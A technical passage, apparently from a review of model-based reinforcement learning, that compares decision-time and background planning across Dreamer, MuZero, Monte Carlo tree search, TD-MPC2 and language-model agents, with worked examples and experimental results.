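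| Part | What it computes | Needed to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | A memory of the past, from the previous memory, observation code and action | Yes |
| Encoder | A compact code for the current observation | Yes |
| Actor | The action | Yes |
| Dynamics predictor | A guess at the observation code, without seeing the observation | No |
| Reward and continuation predictors | The reward, and whether the episode goes on | No |
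| Decoder | A reconstruction of the observation | No |
| Critic | The expected return | No |

The sequence model is the only part of the world model that runs both during rollouts and when the agent acts. During a rollout, it updates the imagined state after each imagined action. When the agent acts, it updates the state once per real step, using the action the agent has already taken. Like Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, Dreamer's actor chooses each action without using the model to predict the outcomes of several possible actions, unlike MuZero, which searches through its model before each move.

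Dreamer 4 has to run more of the model to choose an action, because its policy is a small network attached to the same large transformer that predicts video frames. The agent runs the transformer on the recent past, but it doesn't have to generate future frames or use its reward and value predictions at that point.

A Dreamer agent can therefore have a good model of a task and still perform it badly. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) demonstrates this with DreamerV3 agents that learned four tasks and forgot how to perform one of them. The researchers froze each agent's world model and retrained only the actor, using rollouts that started from stored episodes of the forgotten task. Dreamer's standard training method failed in all three runs. Training the actor to imitate the best quarter of its own imagined rollouts, as judged by the frozen model's reward and value predictions,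 worked in all three. It raised scores in the real task from 0.38–0.66 to 0.85–0.92, out of a maximum of 1. Three runs is few, but the frozen model clearly still contained enough information for the actor to relearn the task, although the agents couldn't use that information until further training had changed the actor.

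## How does an agent plan at the moment of choice?

An agent that plans at decision time must look at least one step ahead. Suppose an agent in the start room of the two-corridor task has the world model and a stored value for each corridor, 10 for L and 4 for R, but no values for its actions. It can't choose an exit from the stored values alone, because they aren't linked to exits. It has to use the model to predict which corridor each exit leads to. It can then discount that corridor's value by one step, which again gives 9 for left and 3.6 for right.

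Sutton and Barto call this an almost degenerate case of decision-time planning. Nearly all the agent's information about the future is in the stored values, so it chooses badly if they are wrong. If the stored value of corridor L were 3, going left would seem to be worth 2.7, and the agent would go right.

Looking two steps ahead fixes this, because the model predicts the reward of 10 in room A and the agent never needs the stored 3. With a perfect model and an imperfect value function, a deeper search usually leads to better choices. A search that reaches the end of the episode doesn't depend on the value function. But deeper searches take longer. The backgammon program TD-Gammon made better moves the further it searched, but it had only a few seconds per move and could look just a few steps ahead, along selected lines of play.

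### Why it helps to search from the current state

Sutton and Barto point out that an agent with a table could get exactly the same result as a deep search by making one-step updates in order from the far end of the search tree back to the current state, so adding up rewards over many steps at once doesn't explain why a deep search works better. Prioritized sweeping also made its updates from back to front in the two-corridor task.

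They attribute the advantage to which states are updated. A search from the current state uses all its computation on states that might come next, while a background planner may use much of its computation on states the agent won't visit for a long time, if ever. As they put it, "when you play checkers, it pays to think about checkers", even if you play more chess over your lifetime. The same applies to memory. A program can't store a separate value for every possible chess position, but it can easily store one for each of the millions of positions it examines from the current one.

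After acting, decision-time planners usually discard the values they computed. This often matters little in a large task, because the agent is unlikely to return to the same state soon.

### Rollouts and the policy improvement theorem

A full search tree soon becomes too large, so a rollout algorithm samples paths through it. It simulates each action many times, using a fixed *rollout policy* for all later choices, and takes the action with the best average return, as in Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon program.

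It isn't obvious why this should help, since the simulated choices are only as good as the rollout policy. The explanation is the *policy improvement theorem*. Let v(s) be the expected return from following the rollout policy from state s, and let q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a first and following the rollout policy after that. The theorem states that if

q(s,a) ≥ v(s),

then a policy that always takes a in state s, and otherwise copies the rollout policy, is at least as good as the rollout policy. If q(s,a) is strictly greater, the new policy is better.

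By assumption, taking a once in s and then going back to the rollout policy doesn't lower the expected return. Taking a again on every later visit to s doesn't lower it either. At least one action always meets the condition, because v(s) is an average of the q(s,a) values, weighted by how often the rollout policy takes each action, and the largest of those values can't be below their average.

For example, if the rollout policy chooses an exit by tossing a coin, the start room is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 6.3 under that policy. The rollouts show that going left is worth 9, so the agent goes left and improves on 6.3.

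The theorem guarantees an improvement over the rollout policy, but not the best possible choice. Suppose corridor R also had a side door leading to a reward of 20, and the rollout policy never used it. Going right and through the door would be worth 18, but every rollout through corridor R would end with the reward of 4, so the agent would still go left. The guarantee also depends on accurate averages, which require a good model and enough rollouts.

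### Model predictive control

A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so an agent controlling it cannot try every action, as a backgammon program can try every legal move. Robots therefore often use *model predictive control*. The agent searches for a good sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the beginning of it, observes the result, and searches again.

One common way to search is the *cross-entropy method*, which *Progress-JEPA* (2026) writes out as an algorithm:

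1. Draw a set of random action sequences from a bell curve, which has its own mean and spread for each action in the sequence.
2. Run every sequence through the model and score the predicted outcome.
3. Keep the best few sequences, and set the mean and spread to match them.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then return the mean.

Each round concentrates its samples around the action sequences that did well in the previous round. A similar method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), takes a weighted average of the sampled sequences, giving better ones more weight. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes these two as the standard methods for planning with many action variables.

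Each candidate sequence is fixed in advance, so its second action can't depend on what the agent sees after the first. Frequent replanning makes up for much of this limitation.

### Monte Carlo tree search

To direct its simulations towards promising actions, Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree with the current state at its root, and stores two numbers for each action in the tree: how many simulations have taken it, and their average return. Each simulation has four steps:

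1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, follow promising actions down to the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion.* Add one or more new states to the tree there.
3. *Simulation.* Let a rollout policy play from that point to the end of the episode.
4. *Backup.* Use the return to update the counts and averages along the path through the tree.

The selection rule has to balance actions that have done well against actions the search has hardly tried. UCT, a well-known version, chooses the action with the highest

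average return + c × √(ln(visits to the state) / visits to the action)

where the constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has run ten simulations from the start room, with c = 1 and returns divided by 10 to keep them between 0 and 1. If nine went left and one went right, left scores 0.9 + 0.51 = 1.41 and right scores 0.36 + 1.52 = 1.88, so the search tries right again. If seven went left and three went right, the scores are 1.47 and 1.24, and the next simulation goes left.

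When time runs out, the agent often takes the most visited action rather than the one with the highest average, since a high average may come from a few lucky simulations. Many programs keep only the part of the tree below the chosen action for the next search.

### MuZero

AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, combined tree search with a neural network to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, but its programmers had to supply the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules with a learned model. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three games and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

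MuZero consists of three functions, which it learns together.

| Function | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Representation (the encoder) | Recent observations | A hidden state |
| Dynamics | A hidden state and an action | A predicted reward and the next hidden state |
| Prediction | A hidden state | A probability for each action, and a value |

The hidden state is a set of numbers that training only requires to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and policies, so it doesn't have to describe the board or screen. In the two-corridor task, the hidden state after "left" wouldn't need to represent a corridor, as long as it led to a predicted value of 10 and a high probability for going forward.

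To choose a move, MuZero encodes its observations and searches from the resulting hidden state. Each simulation follows the tree to its edge, calls the dynamics function once to add a new state, and calls the prediction function once to evaluate it. This value replaces the random playout of ordinary tree search. The selection rule also uses the network's action probabilities:

score = average value + c × probability × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the action)

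For searches of the size MuZero uses, c is about 1.25, and the average values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network's probabilities strongly affect which moves the search tries. Suppose there are two moves, and the first has an average value of 0.5. If the network gives the second move a probability of 10%, the search first tries it after about 30 simulations. If the probability is 1%, the search won't try it in 800 simulations, the number MuZero runs per move in board games. During board-game training, MuZero adds random noise to the probabilities so that the search can try such moves.

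After the search, MuZero picks an action at random in proportion to the number of visits, or some power of it. It then stores the search results and uses them for training. The training procedure takes a stretch of a past game, encodes its first position, and runs the dynamics function for five steps using the actions that MuZero actually took. At each step it adjusts all three functions to reduce three errors:

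- the predicted reward should match the real one;
- the predicted value should match the final result in board games or, in Atari, the next ten rewards plus the search's value for the state after them;
- the predicted probabilities should match the share of visits that the search gave each action.

Training the network to match the search's visit proportions preserves the search's improvement for later decisions. If the network gives a move a probability of 50% and the search makes 90% of its visits to that move, training pushes the network's probability towards 90%. The next search from a similar position then starts with the higher probability.

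So the same search is decision-time planning when it chooses the move and background planning when it trains the network. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze also searches positions from old games again with its latest network. No move depends on these searches, so they are purely background planning. They provided the policy targets for 80% of the variant's training updates. With 200 million frames per Atari game, MuZero Reanalyze's median score was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 431% for the best earlier model-free agent trained on the same amount of data. Hamrick and colleagues later tested how much each use of search contributes to MuZero's performance.

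### Agents that learn how to consult a model

In all the methods so far, people wrote the search procedure, even when the agent learned the model. Other researchers have trained agents to decide how to use a model's predictions, often testing them on the puzzle Sokoban. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single move can make a level impossible to solve.

In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) left the rollouts fixed and trained the agent to interpret them. Before each move, their agent runs one rollout for each possible action through a learned model. A recurrent network summarises each rollout as a list of numbers, and the policy network receives all the summaries along with the real observation. With five-step rollouts, the agent solved 85% of levels, while a standard model-free agent solved under 60% and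 a larger one 70%. Replacing the model with one that just returned the current observation made the agent far worse, so the gain didn't come only from the extra computation.

Learning to interpret the rollouts also protected the agent from a bad model's errors. The agent performed about as well as before when given a model whose predicted images soon had many missing or duplicated objects, presumably because it learned to ignore the later parts of each rollout. Performance fell sharply in a version that simply added up the predicted rewards, as an ordinary rollout algorithm does.

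*Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) keeps the structure of Monte Carlo tree search but trains the parts that people normally design. Each state in the tree stores a list of numbers instead of a visit count and an average value. Neural networks choose which path to simulate, update the lists along it, and turn the list at the root into a move. The agent had a perfect simulator and learned by imitating a conventional tree search that ran about 2,000 simulations per move. With 25 simulations per move, it solved 84% of levels. Conventional tree search with the same number of simulations solved about 30% with a learned value function, and about 65% when it also had a learned policy.

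In *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), the agent controls its own planning. It takes 19 imaginary steps before each real one. At each imaginary step, it chooses an action to send to a learned model and decides whether to return to the present state afterwards. It then receives the model's predictions and a short summary of the rollouts so far. Only real steps earn reward, so using the model helps only if it leads to better real actions. An ordinary model-free algorithm trains the agent, which treats querying the model as just another action.

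This agent solved about 95% of Sokoban levels after 50 million frames, while the same algorithm without the model solved 57%. The search it learned differed from standard search methods. For instance, it abandoned a rollout and started again when it reached a position it couldn't recover from.

All three agents had a model to query and a designated way to query it, unlike the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied.

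### Robots that plan in a latent space

Many current robot planners use model predictive control with a learned model that predicts compact encodings of the scene, often called *latent states*, rather than images. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) starts with a video encoder trained mainly on internet video. It freezes this encoder and uses recordings of a remotely operated robot arm to train a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, of how the encoding will change when the arm moves. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes planning with this predictor as sampling action sequences, predicting where each leads, and scoring each outcome, usually by its distance from an encoding of the goal. A user can therefore set a new task with a picture of the desired result, without a reward function or a trained policy.

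Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, combine planning with more conventional reinforcement learning. Their agent learned 104 simulated control tasks with the same settings throughout. Its planner scores a three-step sequence as

score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ × critic's value at the end

*Dream-MPC* (2026) explains that the planner also evaluates action sequences proposed by a learned policy and starts from its previous plan, shifted forward by one step. The model and the critic train on the executed actions, so planning also affects what the agent learns.

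Recent systems keep this basic loop but change what the model predicts or what the planner searches over. *RoboJEPA* trains a predictor like V-JEPA 2-AC's on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations. *LaLa-World* (2026) describes each candidate action in words before giving it to the model. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) searches over learned codes for movements, predicts how points in the scene will move, and works out the robot's position from those points.

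### What planning at decision time costs

Decision-time planning requires computation at every step. With the default settings given in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), TD-MPC2 tries 512 three-step sequences in each of six rounds, or more than 9,000 model steps for one action, while a reactive policy needs only one pass through a network. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* proposes planning only some of the time. *Progressive Experience Fusion for Multi-Task World Model Control in Endovascular Navigation* (2026), which applies TD-MPC2 to steering a guidewire through arteries, instead adjusts how far ahead the agent plans based on how much its candidate sequences still vary.

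Model errors also build up along a rollout. If each predicted step had an independent 95% chance of being right, every step would be right in 77% of five-step rollouts but only 8% of fifty-step ones. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured this buildup in MuZero agents trained on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The model predicted rewards accurately over short horizons, but its errors grew with each further step. The errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to take, because the model had been trained on little data about them.

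A learned model can be less accurate for actions the agent rarely takes. This is a serious problem for planning, which is most useful when it finds something better than the agent's usual behaviour. He and colleagues tested the effect by removing the policy's guidance from the search and replacing the value network with random rollouts. Search through the learned model then failed completely in two of the three tasks. The policy's guidance had kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate, but this also limited how much the search could improve on the policy.

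Some planners generate future states to aim for, but these targets can be impossible to reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* found that most such agents pursue them without checking whether they are reachable. Training a separate evaluator to reject unreachable targets improved performance considerably.

Shorter searches reduce both the delay and the accumulated error, but they depend more on the value function. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead, so its critic has to estimate the value of everything after that. Short searches also cause problems for a planner that scores outcomes by their distance from a goal image. If a robot arm has to move away from a cup to get around an obstacle, and the detour takes longer than the planning horizon, every sequence that begins the detour will score worse than staying still.

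## Which use does more for performance?

MuZero's search chooses moves and also supplies training targets for its network, so researchers can switch off one use at a time and measure how much the agent's performance drops. Hamrick and colleagues did this in 2020 with eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). The experiment is several years old and covers only agents that learn one task at a time, but it clearly separates the effects of the model's different uses.

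### Five versions of MuZero

All five versions had a learned model. The simplest one looked one step ahead to compute its training targets and took its actions directly from the policy network. The others added full tree search in up to three places. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%. Each score is a median over the eight tasks, with ten training runs per task.

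| Version | Search computes training targets | Search chooses actions in training | Search chooses actions in the final test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the improvement over the simplest version comes from searching during training. Better targets alone add about 22 points, better training actions alone add 20, and the two together add almost 44. Searching during the final test adds only about 10 more.

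This result is only partly due to background planning. During training, the agent uses search both to compute training targets, which is background planning, and to choose actions, which is decision-time planning. The two uses contributed about equally. Choosing actions with search raises the final score because better moves take the agent to more useful states, and the network keeps what it learns there after the search is switched off.

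Cheetah, Sokoban and Go gained more from better targets, and the other five tasks gained more from better training actions. Only Acrobot and Go gained strongly from search in the final test. Sokoban did not, although researchers often use it to test planning.

Agents still learned reasonably good policies in Sokoban and Go when the search used in training looked only two steps ahead.

### Why more search did not help

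Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents larger search budgets in every task except Go. MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher with its usual budget of 10 to 50 simulations per move than without search. With 625 simulations, it scored 4.7 points lower than with the usual budget.

Errors in the learned model could explain this, so the researchers replaced the model with the real simulator. Larger budgets then helped, but usually by only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, with more than double the score at 625 simulations. But the simulator also gave that agent information it could not normally see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

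The value function was a serious problem. The researchers tried *breadth-first search*, which examines every action instead of concentrating on those to which the policy network gives high probability. Scores fell sharply with any amount of it, even when the search used the real simulator and the value function was the only learned part it relied on. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each action once and take the one with the highest value, but this worked much worse than following the policy network.

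The two-corridor task shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent has almost always gone left during training, and its network wrongly gives corridor R a value of 11 instead of 4. A search that tries both exits finds 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 for going right and 9 for going left, so the agent goes right. Without the search, it would have followed its policy and gone left.

The learned model has a similar weakness, since its predictions are worse for actions the agent rarely takes. To test how this affects the search for better policies, He et al. saved MuZero's model and policy at several points in training, then used each model to predict how well the saved policies would perform. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own point in training. In two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that came later.

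A search through such a model can refine what the agent already does. It is much less likely to discover very different behaviour, because the model can't reliably predict whether that behaviour would work.

Even so, full MuZero did substantially better than its policy network alone throughout training in He and colleagues' three tasks. Some of that advantage may come from the value network. When they replaced it with random rollouts, search guided by the policy still beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. They suggest search may have added little in the 2020 experiment because the policy networks were already close to the best possible policy.

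### Policy iteration and value iteration

Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two uses through dynamic programming.

Decision-time planning can be viewed as *policy iteration* at the current state. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy and switching to the actions with the highest estimated values. A simple rollout algorithm goes through this cycle once, and a search does so more than once.

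They treat background planning as *value iteration* over sampled states. Each update sets a state's value to the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state. If the planner samples every state and runs for long enough, it finds the best policy under its model.

The best policy in the model may perform badly in the real environment. Suppose one planner finds the model's best policy and another makes a single improvement to an existing policy. The first planner's policy must be at least as good as the second's in the model, and this also holds in the real environment if the model ranks the two policies correctly. If the model ranks them in the wrong order, the second planner's policy does at least as well in the real environment.

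Alver and Precup showed this in a small grid world with ten models that placed the goal progressively closer to its true position. Decision-time planning did better with the five worst models, and background planning with the other five.

In that test, the decision-time planner could make only one improvement to a fixed policy. In Alver and Precup's 2024 paper, it also learns a value table from real experience, and the simplest versions of decision-time and background planning perform equally well.

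With neural networks, decision-time planning did as well as background planning or better. The 2022 paper compared the two in small grid worlds, some with lava to avoid. Searching 15 steps ahead instead of one made the decision-time planner only slightly worse. The background planner learned more slowly the more simulated experience it trained on, and when it trained only on simulated experience, it sometimes never got close to the best performance. Alver and Precup's explanation is that simulated steps can damage the value function, while their decision-time planner updates its values only from real steps.

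The decision-time planner's advantage was larger when the task changed. The background planner adapted more slowly to new tasks, which the paper attributes to its model continuing to generate experience that resembled the old ones. On unfamiliar tasks with no further training, the decision-time planner did significantly better at every level of difficulty.

These results don't contradict the MuZero experiment, because the two background planners work differently. Alver and Precup's planner learns from single simulated steps, as Dyna does, while MuZero trains its policy on search results. So the comparison is evidence against only one common kind of background planning, and only in small grid worlds.

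### Newer results in continuous control

Several recent comparisons use TD-MPC2, which plans three steps ahead with a learned model. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* tested the agent with and without its planner on 103 simulated tasks from four collections: DMControl (mostly making simulated bodies move), Meta-World and ManiSkill2 (robot manipulation), and MyoSuite (control of simulated muscles). The paper also trained a separate small network to imitate the planner. The DreamerV3 scores come from the original TD-MPC2 paper.

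| Agent | DMControl, average return | Meta-World, success | MyoSuite, success | ManiSkill2, success | Time per step in DMControl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 with its planner | 820 | 84% | 40% | 65% | 27.3 ms |
| TD-MPC2's policy alone | 560 | 82% | 18% | 48% | 1.9 ms |
| Network that imitates the planner | 623 | 87% | 35% | 19% | 1.6 ms |
| DreamerV3 | 735 | 70% | 14% | 34% | 3.2 ms |

The planner made a large difference in DMControl and almost none in Meta-World. The ManiSkill2 figures have margins of error of around 40 to 55 points, which are too wide to support a conclusion.

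DreamerV3 is the only agent in the table whose policy learned from rollouts inside a model, and TD-MPC2 with its planner beat it in every collection. But the two agents differ in much more than when they plan. In Meta-World, TD-MPC2 beat DreamerV3 by 12 points even without its planner, so planning at decision time can't explain most of the lead it has with its planner there.

Removing TD-MPC2's planner isn't a fair test of background planning either. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* that TD-MPC2 trains its policy in a model-free way. They found that this policy performed about as well as the planner on an easy task, making a two-legged walker run, but much worse on harder tasks with a humanoid and a dog.

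A weak policy also makes the planner worse. TD-MPC2's critic estimates how much reward the policy would collect after the planned steps, but the planner will be choosing those later actions. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the policy to imitate the planner, and trained the critic on predictions from the model. The policy came closer to the planner, and the planner also improved. Across 42 tasks, the agent learned from less data than earlier methods.

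*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports a related problem in which critics in this kind of agent overestimate values. Keeping the policy close to the actions the planner took greatly reduced the overestimation. In both papers, changing how the policy learned helped the planner.

Planning helps more on some robot tasks than on others. *Slot-MPC* (2026), a planner whose model represents a scene as separate objects, did little or no better than its own policy on some tasks but notably better on more complex manipulation tasks.

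### Language-model agents

A language model can serve as a world model by predicting, in text, what would happen after an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such models, distinguishes between using them before deployment and using them while the agent acts. It describes the same trade-off between depth and computation as in game search.

*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches on household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated environment. All the agents used the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

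| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training, no lookahead | 17.1% |
| No extra training, lookahead while acting | 35.7% |
| Imitates expert demonstrations | 67.9% |
| Imitates experts and learns to predict what follows actions | 82.8% |
| Trained with imagined futures, and looks ahead while acting | 85.1% |

The demonstrations account for much of training's large apparent advantage over lookahead. Lookahead added about 19 points for agents without extra training, and learning to predict added 15 for agents that imitated experts. Learning to predict is not quite background planning, because the agent in the fourth row doesn't practise on simulated experience. The agent that used the model both in training and while acting did best, though only by about 2 points.

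An accurate world model does little for an agent that uses it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models a copy of their environment in which to try out actions before taking them. In tasks such as Sokoban and navigation, all but the GPT-5 models did worse on average with this perfect simulator than without it. Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents often misinterpreted its predictions or failed to act on them.

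The experiment's design may account for part of the drop, because each simulated action seems to have used up one of the agent's limited turns. The tested language models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 4, are also well behind current ones. The result still shows that access to a good world model helps decision-time planning only if the agent queries it at the right times and uses the answers well.

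*Internalizing the Future* (2026) gives two other reasons to train the predictions into the agent instead. Consulting a separate simulator takes extra computation, and the simulator may not match the agent's policy well.

### When each use wins

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a controller that repeatedly chose between a reactive policy and a planner with an accurate model. The reactive policy had learned only half of the task layouts. The controller received a measure of the policy's uncertainty and was trained to finish as quickly as possible, including the time spent planning. In all five environments, it did better than always reacting or always planning to a fixed depth.

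**Response time** is the clearest factor. In this experiment, each move took one unit of time and each step of planning took half a unit, so a plan of k steps cost

k + 0.5k = 1.5k.

A ten-step plan took 15 units of time, so reacting was better whenever the policy could reach the goal in fewer than 15 moves. When the researchers made planning slower, the controller planned less often. It sometimes accepted poor reactive moves in unfamiliar layouts because planning would have taken even longer.

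Trying fewer action sequences doesn't always make a planner much faster. When *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* cut the number TD-MPC2 tries from 512 to 64, the time per step barely changed, because most of that time was fixed GPU overhead. The DMControl score fell from 820 to 639.

Decision-time planning has the advantage in new situations, provided that what the agent has learned still works there. Labiosa and Hanna's controller used its reactive policy more often as the share of familiar layouts rose, and never planned when all of them were familiar. It also stopped planning when the reactive policy could keep learning from the planner's actions, by which point background training had made decision-time planning unnecessary.

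The evidence is weaker when the planner relies on learned components. Hamrick and colleagues tested Minipacman agents in new mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but they still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

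In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, adding noise and physical disturbances lowered TD-MPC2's DMControl score by 25% and the score of the network that imitated its planner by 35%. In Meta-World, the disturbances reduced both to about 50% success.

Model accuracy matters for both uses, but errors affect them differently. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that the model's errors affect a decision-time planner anew at every step. A background planner stores the effects of those errors in its policy, so it takes longer to benefit from a corrected model. According to *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), decision-time planning is particularly effective when the model is accurate but the policy or value function is not.

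An unpredictable environment also makes long plans less useful. When Labiosa and Hanna added a little noise to the agent's actions, the share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. Their agent carried out each plan to the end without checking it, so noise would probably do less harm to a planner that replans after every move.

**The size of the state space** is a less reliable guide to how much search at decision time will help. The quality of the stored policy in the states the agent actually reaches seems to matter more. If a task is small enough for a background planner to compute every value correctly, searching again can't improve the choice, so search should help more in large tasks. But in the final test, Acrobot, a pendulum with two joints, gained strongly from search, while Ms. Pacman, which has a vast number of possible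 screens, did not.

An agent can also use background planning for most of its choices and save decision-time planning for the rest. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* combined TD-MPC2 with the network that imitates its planner, and ran the planner only in states that differed enough from familiar ones. In DMControl, the agent planned on 18% of steps and took about a quarter of the full planner's time per step. It scored 785, close to the full planner's 820. Planning on every fifth step, whatever the state, took about as long and scored 743.

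## If planning requires a world model, which use does it require?

Most of the agents in those comparisons learned a world model, but many of them made no predictions when they acted. Whether they all planned depends on what planning requires. One common view is that planning requires using an internal world model to predict the results of actions. Bush and colleagues report that earlier research followed a similar convention, counting an agent as planning at decision time only if it consulted an explicit model to select its actions.

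This *necessary-condition view* is ambiguous, because "uses" could mean several things. It has at least four readings:

- *Training:* the agent learned with the help of a world model.
- *Encoding:* an investigator could recover a world model, or part of one, from the finished agent.
- *Influence:* predictions made after the agent sees its current state affect what it does next.
- *Comparison:* the agent predicts the consequences of several options and chooses between them on that basis.

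An agent that compares options by their predicted consequences must contain enough information to make those predictions, and it lets them influence its choice. It need not have been trained. For example, a chess program that searches with hand-written rules compares moves by their consequences but may never have learned anything.

### Four systems compared

The readings give different answers for the same systems.

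| System | Training: did it learn with a model? | Encoding: does it contain a recoverable model? | Influence: do new predictions affect its choice? | Comparison: does it compare predicted outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q's finished value table | Yes | Sometimes, in part | No | No, only stored values |
| Dreamer's actor | Yes | Unknown for the actor alone | Not by design | Not by design |
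| MuZero, with search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary thermostat | No | No | No | No |

The two-corridor task shows how a value table can contain part of a model. Suppose an investigator has the whole table and knows the discount factor and that only the last step gives a reward. The investigator could notice that 9 is 0.9 × 10 and 3.6 is 0.9 × 4, and conclude that going left leads to corridor L and going right to corridor R. The agent only checks which number is larger, without working out where each action leads.

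A stored value is a kind of prediction, since it estimates future reward. The influence reading therefore has to specify when the agent makes the prediction. Otherwise, any agent that looked up a value would count as planning.

The entries for Dreamer's actor are marked "not by design" because a neural network might still learn to simulate and compare futures, even though nobody gave it a procedure for this.

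A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Some people would still say it contains a model, because the good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is usually taken to mean that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. The theorem's users then interpret this policy as a model. But a deterministic policy may take the same action in every state, so by this standard a switch stuck in the "on" position could be a model of the room.

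### What researchers mean by planning

Sutton and Barto give the broadest definition of planning, which covers any use of a model to produce or improve a policy. They argue that the planning methods they cover share one structure. The model generates simulated experience, and the agent uses that experience to compute values, which it then uses to improve the policy. The methods differ only in which updates they make, in what order, and how long they keep the results.

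Dyna-Q therefore plans whenever it makes a simulated update, but looking up an entry in its finished value table isn't planning, because the lookup doesn't take a model as input.

Hamrick and colleagues define planning as using a learned or given model to construct imagined trajectories or plans. This definition covers MuZero's search and the rollouts that train Dreamer's actor. It doesn't cover the actor's choices, since the actor constructs no imagined trajectories when it acts. Like Sutton and Barto's definition, it doesn't depend on when planning happens.

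The definition used by Bush and colleagues is narrower because it covers only decision-time planning, in which the agent forms, evaluates and acts on sequences of possible future actions. It is also broader because the agent doesn't need an explicit world model and can predict the consequences of those actions by any method. Bush and colleagues were studying a model-free agent, so a definition that required an explicit model would have ruled out planning from the start.

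This conflicts with the necessary-condition view only if a world model has to be a separate component. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. A network that can predict that a certain push will trap a box in a corner has a world model in this sense, even if the prediction is spread across several layers and the network can predict little else.

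Bush and colleagues compare their definition with how neuroscientists understand planning, citing a 2022 review by Marcelo Mattar and Máté Lengyel, *Planning in the brain*. Mattar and Lengyel classify planning algorithms by the design choices that AI researchers make, then look for signs of each in neural and behavioural data. They find evidence across several species that, when representing future states, the brain concentrates on some possibilities, looks a limited distance ahead, and considers them one after another. They think the data can't yet show which algorithm the brain uses.

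A later model of human behaviour also has planning happen before a choice. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes a network that can pause to sample imagined action sequences from its own policy. The network learns to do this when the benefit is worth the time.

### What a general agent must encode

The encoding reading has the most mathematical support. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode an accurate model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

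The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent can observe the full state and can get from any state to any other. The theorem wouldn't apply to the two-corridor task, because there is no way back from room A or B.

The agent follows a deterministic policy that takes the history so far and a goal as inputs. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

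Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. An investigator who can see only the agent's policy can then estimate P with

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for agents that can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.07 for depth 101. A more reliable agent, or one that can achieve longer goals, must encode a more accurate model.

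The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 70% of the time, and an investigator wants to extract this number from the agent. The investigator sets a goal that the agent can achieve in either of two ways, each involving ten pushes:

- press the left button first, and then have the door open at most k times;
- press the right button first, and then have the door open more than k times.

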